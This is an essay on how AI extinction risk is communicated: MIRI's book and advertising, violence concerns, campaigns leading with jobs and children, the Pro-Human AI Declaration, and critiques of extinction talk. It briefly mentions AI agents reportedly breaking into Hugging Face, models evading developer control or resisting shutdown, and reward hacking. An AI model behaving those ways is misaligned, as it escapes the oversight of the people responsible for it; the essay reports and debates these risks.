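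The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, and its endorsers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, but journalists either hailed it or dismissed it. Three months after publication, MIRI (2025) wrote that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. MIRI had found its meetings with policymakers more productive than a year before, and some members of Congress had said that the book influenced their thinking. One of them held up a copy in Congress the following January, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026).

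All of this evidence comes from MIRI itself, and most of it is anecdotal. In the same 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI said it still needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication work. It planned to spend about $3.2 million of its roughly $8 million budget for 2026 on outreach. The lack of measurement may be related to MIRI's theory of persuasion. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book described MIRI as betting that the public is sick of messages tested on focus groups. But MIRI could check whether people understand its message without softening it.

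### The advertisement that doesn't explain itself

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, made with the creative agency Don't Panic, based on the argument from consent. The website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. Visitors read that AI companies have signed them up to accept that AI is already escaping control, that its makers do not understand how it works and that it will very likely kill everyone. They can add their names to a list of people who refuse.

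The campaign's film drew criticism from inside the community almost immediately. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending and the plan to show the film in cinemas, but doubted that it would convince anyone new to the subject. According to rcc, neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence, and the film gave no reason to believe its claim that superintelligence threatens everything we love. rcc argued that most people already agree human extinction would be bad, so making them feel that again changes nothing unless the film connects the feeling to AI.

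Two other users defended the film. Caleb Biddulph argued that plenty of people already know the idea of AI killing off humans from films like *The Terminator*, and that many respond better when emotion comes before argument. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, since an issue with no advertisements looks like one few people care about. In reply to Biddulph, rcc wrote that most people judge AI by bad helpdesk chatbots, which makes killer robots seem very far away.

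The criticism is a little unfair to the website, which does describe OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and explains that developers grow AI systems, more like breeding animals than writing programs. But neither explains to a newcomer why a superintelligence would kill people. MIRI has published that argument elsewhere, in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building a superintelligence would therefore be lethally dangerous.

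That is too much for a short film, but the film could fit a definition. ControlAI's home page defines superintelligent AI in one sentence, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". MIRI may have meant the film only to introduce the idea, since its 2024 strategy imagined people hearing about it on a talk show or social media and then looking up something more durable. The film would then have to make viewers curious enough to look, and a message test could have checked whether it did before the campaign paid for cinema screens.

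### Could the warning push someone to violence?

Someone who believes a few companies are about to kill everyone might decide attacking them is the lesser evil. Critics raised this objection after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Nobody was hurt, according to *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026), but prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. The White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "doomers" needed to look at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of AI doom rhetoric, told Fortune that insisting on imminent extinction, as Yudkowsky does, can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence.

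Some advocates have gone further than predicting extinction. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced of a podcast in which he said people should respond to the AI race by setting fire to the laboratories. He told Transformer that he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down. Sherman had discovered the subject through Yudkowsky's blunt 2023 article in TIME, but he became a liability to the field when his own language went too far.

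It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI said none of the suspect's messages in its chat group explicitly called for violence, though Fortune reported that it had flagged one as ambiguous. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) mentioned new details about his mental health. People can also be hostile to AI executives without believing that AI could cause extinction. Transformer found that AI safety insiders condemned the attack, while the people cheering it online were from outside the AI world, much as others had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024.

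Krishnan's critics also pointed out that AI executives often warn of disaster themselves. Altman had signed the 2023 statement. Hours after the attack, he wrote that fear about AI "is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

The main reply to the objection is Transformer's comparison with climate activism, whose decades of existential warnings have not led to widespread violence against oil executives. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, also told Fortune that groups that want to destroy technology violently are clearly distinct from those that want regulation or a pause.

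The comparison with climate is only partly reassuring. Climate change is gradual and has millions of contributors, while warnings of extinction from AI usually concern a handful of companies with famous leaders, and often a deadline a few years away. Some environmental activists have also committed arson. The Earth Liberation Front burned down buildings at a Colorado ski resort in 1998, though over the loss of wildlife habitat rather than climate change.

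The critics' evidence is no better, because it is one suspect among the many millions of people who have now heard the warning. Attacks like this are so rare that extinction messages could double the danger or leave it unchanged, and no one could tell which from the record. Counting threats against AI company staff before and after Coxon's post went viral would be more informative than either the arrest or the analogy.

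## The case for starting from jobs, children and other everyday harms

Some people who share MIRI's fear of extinction prefer not to open with it. John Sherman, who now runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants advocates to seek out people who are worried about their children or a new data center, and to recruit ordinary people to talk to their neighbors. Alex McCoy of Humans First calls such worries "symptoms". He sees the underlying problem as a few investors and executives gathering enormous power with nothing to restrain them, and he thinks extinction campaigners are fighting the same problem from another angle. He follows the community organizing rule of putting the people most affected at the center because they will fight hardest.

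Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest written case for this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to engage the public on AI risk. They argue that people act on harms they can picture in their own lives, so campaigners should lead with jobs and children. In their view, once enough people demand action, politicians will pass broad rules that campaigners can steer to cover catastrophes too.

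In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but 57% worried about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that most people see AI as one of many things making life less stable, rather than as a problem of its own. But they also report that around 60% of people in various polls worry about losing control of AI, so the polls don't show that everyday harms worry more people. Their case for starting with everyday harms depends more on a message test, in which extinction came last of six themes, and on three ideas from psychology.

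### Three borrowed ideas

The first idea is that people avoid thinking about death. On this view, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention but then makes them dismiss the message. Trippenbach and colleagues take this from terror management theory, whose proponents argue that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to what they already believe. The studies they cite are about people who break cultural rules, conversations with cancer patients and advertising for brands, and none tested a warning about AI. The evidence for the theory is also weaker than they suggest. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants in total, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings.

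Even if the theory is right, it doesn't fit their advice very well. Their main example of a story that engaged the public is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. A parent who avoids reminders of death would, on this theory, avoid that story too. They also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success. They say the danger didn't feel abstract because many viewers remembered the Second World War. That may explain why viewers could imagine the danger, but not why a film about mass death didn't put them off.

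The second idea is that people underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. Experiments have found this since the 1970s, even among highly educated people who know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, to seem unrealistic to readers. That is plausible, and it fits the gap between what Anthropic's staff and the public expect by 2030. But the classic experiments asked people to extend a series of numbers themselves, whereas a campaigner can tell people where the trend leads. The bias should also make people underestimate how many jobs AI will take, so it is not a reason to prefer a message about jobs.

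The third idea, that people engage poorly with anything they can't relate to themselves, is the most intuitive, but the self-reference effect measured by psychologists is mainly about memory. In the original 1977 experiment, people remembered adjectives better after deciding whether the words described them. The experiment didn't test whether they would be more likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Seismic's own survey also provides a counterexample in the World Guardians, one of the two groups Seismic considers easiest to mobilize. They mostly feel that their own jobs are safe, and they worry about future generations, climate change and AI in warfare.

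Trippenbach and colleagues admit that applying these theories to AI is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence for it. Messages about extinction could do badly in tests for another reason, such as people finding extinction unlikely. Campaigners could answer disbelief with better evidence, but that wouldn't help if people were refusing to think about death.

### Did years of extinction warnings fail?

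Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that three years of prominent warnings after ChatGPT's release did not mobilize the public. They cite Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 but were otherwise very low, and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the news about Raine in August 2025, when searches for "AI suicide" jumped.

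Search data is a poor measure of mobilization, as they partly concede. Someone who hears that a teenager died after talking to a chatbot will search for something like "AI suicide", while someone alarmed by Geoffrey Hinton is more likely to search for his name than for "AI extinction". Google also scales its charts to the highest point, so a term can look flat beside a huge news story even if many people are searching for it. People can also read about a tragedy without taking any political action.

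The data also stops a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation post, an extinction warning that spread far more widely than any comparable one. The post's reach makes it hard to accept their suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject. Their claim about mobilization has held up better, because attention isn't the same as organizing, and the people who organized in 2026 were mostly fighting more local problems. Platformer reported that the number of groups opposing data centers had doubled to 833, and that opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter. By contrast, a San Francisco protest against the AI race that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer.

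This supports the idea that people act on what affects their lives, but it is weaker evidence about messaging, because Seismic did not test data centers as a theme and residents could notice a construction site without a campaign. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats these land disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, gives campaigners little credit for the shift in opinion. In *The Critics are Right*, she attributes much of it to the AI industry's bad behavior and the "almost comically villainous way" its billionaires talk.

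### From chatbots to catastrophe

Seismic also argues that rules against everyday harms will help prevent catastrophes. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, legislators might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against graver risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, in which separate campaigns over air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single agenda. They call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and warn that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

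Some of these rules would carry over better than others. An employee who reports that a chatbot is harming teenagers needs much the same protection as one who reports that a model is evading its developers' control. But testing whether a chatbot encourages suicide doesn't show whether a more capable model would resist being shut down.

Politicians have so far responded mostly to voters' own complaints. Weigel (2026) wrote in *The year tech started losing* that the data center backlash had turned both Democrats and Republicans into AI skeptics. In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor, a close Trump ally, attacked his opponent for suggesting that the state could become a data hub for the world. But Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's new restrictions, which Axios described in August, concern energy costs, jobs, the environment and giving municipalities more say over development,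 none of which makes a powerful model easier to control.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The most ambitious attempt to link the two kinds of concern began in January 2026, when the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, where church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives. The institute excluded AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, said corporate interests tend to take over such meetings. In March the coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles.

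The signatories wanted different things:

- Unions: Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, saw a match with her union's guardrails for AI in schools. She told Nguyen that legislators could resist teachers alone but would be nervous if other unions, religious groups and people from the other party joined them. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wants performers to control the use of their voices and likenesses.
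- Family and faith groups: Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley of trying to supplant "the human person and our families", according to Hardin (2026) in the institute's press release. The Congress of Christian Leaders signed, as did groups led by bereaved parents.
- Progressives: Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America objected to the unequal distribution of wealth and to the psychological effects of living online.
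- AI safety groups: PauseAI and ControlAI signed, as did MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon. So did the Seismic Foundation, Humans First and Sherman's group.

The preamble, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) wrote itself, connects these concerns as parts of a "race to replace", in which companies first replace people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", and then in most jobs and decisions. In this account, a parent's worry about a chatbot and an actor's worry about a digital double both concern early stages of losing control to machines. One principle combines the two kinds of harm in a single sentence, calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible for banned products aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

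Another principle would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support. But the word "extinction" appears in neither the preamble nor the principles, so a teachers' union can back a ban that MIRI would welcome without saying it believes AI could kill everyone. The 2023 statement, by contrast, named extinction but contained no specific demands.

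People agreed easily on principles, and Nguyen reported that even the least popular one had the support of 94% of those at the meeting. Keeping the signatories together on policy was harder. About three weeks after publication, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, the actors' union endorsed a White House plan that would stop states from making their own AI rules. The union liked the plan's protections for performers. The endorsement broke none of the 33 principles, which don't mention state laws. But the Senate had rejected a similar idea the summer before, which Leicht counts as one of the safety community's few recent victories. In May, as Sparks (2026) reported in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, Weingarten called for less technology in classrooms and a tax on big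 technology companies.

Advocates may be able to call for a ban on superintelligence directly, without leading with more popular demands. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe, only slightly fewer than the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. However, the institute was testing its own principles, and it asked people to choose between opposing statements, which measures whether they support a policy but not how much the issue matters to them.

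### Would a movement for everything drop extinction?

Leicht expects a broad movement to become an "everything bagel" of populist commitments. Anger at corporations, environmental worries and concern about inequality all lead to clearer demands than extinction risk does, so they would gradually take over the movement. A politician could then satisfy it with any popular AI law, even one that did nothing about catastrophic risk. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety similarly feared that passionate people who understood the subject poorly would overwhelm the alliance. He gave arguments over data centers' water use as an example.

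The declaration's publicity partly supports this. The campaign group Ekō, which is collecting signatures for it, presents it as a fight against "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman". Another sign-up page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, mentions the ban on superintelligence above the form, but the short pledge people sign is about dignity, creativity, work and relationships. Days after the declaration came out, the Future of Life Institute announced a partnership with Florida to train crisis counselors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The form could grow into a wider system for reporting AI incidents, but the counselor training is useful only for harm from AI companions.

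Transformer responds that extinction already ranks last among the public's AI concerns, so it may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all. That is a fair reason to start with a coalition, but it doesn't explain what would keep extinction on the agenda once bargaining begins.

PauseAI has a better answer. Felix de Simone, an organizer at its US branch, told Transformer that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. A coalition that shares one demand has less to trade away than one with 33 principles, even if its members have different motives. Leicht's own example, Britain's Leave campaign, supports this. It united people who disliked the European Union for very different reasons, and it won. He stresses that nobody could redirect those voters to another issue afterwards. That would be a serious problem if the right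 AI policy keeps changing, but it matters less to PauseAI, which thinks it already knows what to ask for.

Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, thinks the climate movement survives its many disagreements because everyone in it wants to slow warming. She suggested that AI groups might meet regularly to look for their own common aim. The New Orleans meeting was a start, but it produced 33 principles rather than a single aim.

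Leicht partly agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues. They cite him approvingly when they advise against a movement focused only on AI safety, and he would welcome separate groups for workers or artists, but he objects to joining them into one movement. The LessWrong post *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes a different distinction. It accepts politics that AI safety can't avoid, such as regulating computing power, but calls positions on immigration or the Middle East "a tax on the mission" because they reduce credibility with people who don't already agree. That objection may apply less to jobs and child safety, because those concerns are about AI.

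### Is it candid to lead with lesser worries?

If someone thinks AI could kill everyone but talks only about jobs, listeners may reasonably feel misled when they find out. The Dossier's polemic *Astroturf and EA Dollars* already accuses Humans First of hiding the effective altruists who founded it. That accusation is close to the astroturfing attack that Leicht predicted, although the group's origins are not secret. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites an NBC report that the Center for AI Safety incubated Humans First and gave it a loan to start. At a Humans First meeting in New York, the organizer Jeremy Ornstein told the audience that AI "is not a problem of the future", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. He signed the declaration as a member of the Center for AI Safety, whose best-known message is about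 a future problem.

People can sincerely worry about both everyday harms and superintelligence. Sherman tells interviewers which worry comes first for him. The declaration's other signatories almost certainly knew what the safety groups wanted, since the text includes the ban on superintelligence and PauseAI was at the meeting. Members of a coalition don't need to share every fear, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme ones.

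That reply works for allies who negotiated the text, but less well for someone who skims the page and signs a petition about work and relationships. Campaigners could easily fix this by saying early on that they also fear something worse, and letting people decide whether they care. Leicht's preferred alternative has the same weakness. One advantage he sees in narrow groups is that outsiders wouldn't identify them as mainly about AI safety, so a scandal in one would do less damage to the rest. But members of such a group would have good reason to want to know if safety funders were paying for it.

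## The case against letting AI specialists decide which risks count

Leicht, MIRI and the Seismic Foundation disagree about tactics, but they all start with a danger that AI safety specialists have identified and ask how to get other people to act on it. Their critics object to that starting point. Scholars of AI ethics, who mostly study how existing AI systems treat people, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that is already happening. Both left-wing writers and technology investors suspect that people who warn of extinction benefit from doing so. Researchers in science and technology studies have a more basic objection, which would hold even if every warning were sincere and correct. They think the public should help decide which risks matter, rather than leaving that decision to specialists.

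### Present harms and limited attention

The distraction charge became prominent soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of the paper's authors responded angrily. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that warnings about "powerful digital minds" treat the software as responsible for what its builders do, and so excuse companies too easily. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have",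 according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Contractors also do repetitive and often traumatic work labeling data so that chatbots don't produce the worst material. Hanna and Bender accused corporate laboratories of publishing research that misdirects regulators toward "imaginary scenarios".

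Critics rarely explain how a focus on extinction would distract from other risks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* at least offers a mechanism. It argues that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so if enough prominent people prioritize extinction, others will focus on it too.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that because resources are limited, officials and researchers should spend most of their effort on risks more urgent than extinction, though it calls the alignment problem real and supports continued research on it. This ranking assumed there was "plenty of time", because AI agents then seemed far from matching even an ordinary human technician at AI research. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so this reason for giving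 extinction a lower priority no longer holds. Resources are still limited, but that alone doesn't determine which risk should come first.

Marcus (2026) repeated the charge in September 2026, when Coxon resigned. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he complained that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. But he defended Coxon against personal attacks and was glad the post showed what people inside the laboratories were thinking.

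### What extinction headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three survey experiments they ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for half of those in the second study, who were British.

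Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real articles in the style of the New York Times. Some read only about existential risks, some only about immediate harms, and some only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

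The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
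| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made participants think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing everyday damage too. They rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and immediate harms remained their main concern even after they read about extinction.

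The awkward result is a 0.42-point fall in how significant people thought immediate harms would be, which is what the distraction charge predicts. It was the largest effect on any of the ten-point scales and narrowly missed significance after correction, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. But the fall did not reappear in the third study, which had 4,800 participants, and a rough calculation from its published figures suggests that a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The paper's title therefore overstates the finding a little. Hoes's wording was better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

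The experiments also have limits that a larger sample would not fix. Each participant saw five headlines once, which is very different from weeks of alarming news, and then rated each risk on a separate scale. Someone can rate two risks eight out of ten, whereas an editor with limited space on the front page has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, but their published test of distraction uses only the separate ratings.

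The experiments measured individuals, but the critics' complaint was mostly about institutions. Hanna and Bender, for example, worried about what regulators pay attention to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of the research, saying that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction charge but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

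The evidence on institutions is less systematic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction charge into separate claims, for example that talk of extinction leads politicians to regulate future AI instead of present AI, and finds most of them unsupported. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic risk. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings of 2023, and foundations continued to fund organizations that work on present harms.

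International summits are a better example for the critics. The 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park concentrated on extreme risks, a focus that Swoboda and colleagues defend because global meetings tend to discuss global problems. But Brookings reports that policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of 2025. In Britain, the charge that extreme risks are a distraction seems to have influenced Parliament. The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

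The analysis by Swoboda and colleagues has a co-author who works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. Its examples show that present harms received some attention, but not how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A stronger study would follow a parliamentary committee or a newsroom through a surge of extinction coverage and record what it dropped to make room.

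### Who benefits from the warning?

The usual accusation from the left is that extinction talk works as advertising, because a machine that could end humanity sounds worth an enormous investment. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls it "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour writes that people like Coxon and Hubinger probably believe what they say. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can "surely handle some work emails". He also thinks a warning can be sincere and still help sales, especially when OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings.

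Some critics combine this accusation with the distraction charge. Undark published the argument that executives give up far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the immediate harms of their products. Bender made a similar point to the BBC in May 2026, describing companies as telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited labor (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

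There is little evidence that the warnings work as advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. When companies pay to reach customers, they apparently prefer to show AI helping with tasks such as organizing a book club. Swoboda and colleagues also found no evidence that extinction talk had caused the growth in investment, which weakens a reply Seymour could make, that the warnings are aimed at investors. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry.

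Technology investors instead accuse AI companies of spreading fear to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He used an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers supported it because they profited from illegal sales. In Andreessen's view, sincere reformers usually provide cover for people with something to gain. His example is the banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Its supporters hoped it would deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger. He told a podcast that big companies want a "government-protected cartel" in AI (Fortune, 2023).

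David Sacks brought the accusation into government in October 2025, when, as the White House's AI adviser, he said that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks had left his post by August 2026 but was still repeating the charge, Fortune (2026) reported.

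Gebru also says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", but she means something different. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division of lobbying to regulate themselves and so avoid liability under existing laws. She thinks Anthropic is frightening people to get less regulation, whereas Sacks thinks it wants more. Both could be partly right, since a company might want weak rules that it helped to write. But to prove the accusation, a critic would have to name a particular rule and show which companies gain from it.

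The accusation also fits some speakers much better than others. Chief executives gain if people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful, and employees who own shares may too. A professor's gain is less obvious. Volunteers who helped organize the 2023 extinction statement made this point in TIME, writing that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Gebru and colleagues had already argued that many academics in the field depend on Silicon Valley for money, which is a reason to check who funds a particular professor, but not to dismiss all professors. The accusation fits campaigners even less well, because MIRI's proposed shutdown is hard to explain as an attempt to promote the industry's products.

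Andreessen also counts safety researchers and activists as bootleggers, because they are "paid to be doomers". But if a salary is enough to discredit someone, almost everyone in the debate is discredited. Andreessen's own firm invests in AI companies that new rules might burden. Brookings discloses that Meta is a general donor, but says that no donation influenced its findings. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also argued that present problems with AI deserved full attention and that the more futuristic predictions were speculative. His argument shows that a large AI company can find the distraction charge useful, though that doesn't make the charge wrong.

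According to Swoboda and colleagues, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If the allegation is true, OpenAI tried to keep some warnings quiet and did not see all of them as good publicity.

Proving that someone profits from warning that no one could control a superintelligence wouldn't settle whether the warning is true. Andreessen himself writes that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits, although he goes on to question people's motives. Motives matter most when listeners can't check a claim for themselves, and most people can't check Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction. They can reasonably give less weight to an executive's warning than to the same warning from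 someone with nothing to sell.

### Should the public choose the questions?

Hanna and Bender want policymakers to listen to independent scholars and activists instead of corporate laboratories. That might well improve policy, but it would mostly replace one group of specialists with another. A tradition in science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society shape each other, asks for more than this. It objects to persuasion campaigns because someone has already decided what the problem is and the public is only asked to agree.

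The argument is much older than the debate about AI. In *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990), Daniel Fiorino argued for involving ordinary people in decisions about risk because they have a democratic right to take part, their involvement makes decisions more legitimate, and their judgments can be as sound as those of experts. The Cumbrian sheep farmers, who knew things about their land that the scientists had missed, illustrate the third reason. James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis added in *See-through Science* (2004) that people should be involved early, while they can still ask who needs a technology and who would benefit from it. If officials wait until a product is nearly finished, there may be little left to discuss except its safety.

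Philip Ball makes a similar argument about AI in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complaining that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate. He describes a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the important question is why journalists assume that the people who build a technology know best how it will affect society. He is less interested in disputing the estimate. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, objects that many leading supporters of AI treat superintelligence as inevitable. People who accept that can discuss how to live with the technology, but have no reason to discuss whether to build it.

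Critics disagree about which members of the public should have a say. Gebru and colleagues want to hear from the people most affected by AI, such as immigrants facing automated border surveillance, workers traumatized by filtering chatbot output, artists and gig workers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related objection for poorer countries, where misinformation has already done serious damage. It argues that wealthy countries' fear of extinction attracts investment to the digital economy while people elsewhere bear the burden.

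Deliberation, a different method, brings together a cross-section of the public to study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A randomly chosen group of a hundred people might include no content moderators, but it would represent the many people who have no settled view and no organization to speak for them. Unlike poll respondents, its members can question experts who disagree with one another, and can object if they think they have been given the wrong question. The strongest reason to consult them is that a specialist may be able to estimate the chance of an accident, but has no special authority to say how much danger is acceptable in return for cheaper medicine, or who should bear it.

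The obvious reply is that people can't set priorities among dangers they don't understand. Making Science Public's *Public engagement with AI*, a blog post by a writer sympathetic to public involvement, acknowledges this difficulty. During a webinar about listening to more diverse voices, the writer could follow very little of what AI researchers were saying online, because much of alignment research is mathematics. The post adds that AI feels different from other technical fields "because the stakes are so high and the timeline is so compressed".

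When the public sets the agenda, the least familiar dangers are the least likely to come up, which is a serious problem. Few people outside the field would think to raise reward hacking, in which an AI system learns to score well on its training measure without doing what its developers wanted. Specialists can explain it to an assembly in plain words, but then the organizers have to choose the specialists. An assembly briefed only by Bender would probably produce different priorities from one briefed only by Yudkowsky. Whoever writes the briefing materials therefore has a good deal of power, so organizers would need to let opposing experts review them.

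Most laws take longer than the several months an assembly would need, and officials can adopt temporary measures while it meets. The objection that an assembly would take too long is therefore weaker than it looks, although several months might be too slow if Shlegeris is right about how soon disaster could come. The objection is strong in an emergency that a government could deal with in days, but nobody proposes to call an assembly for that.

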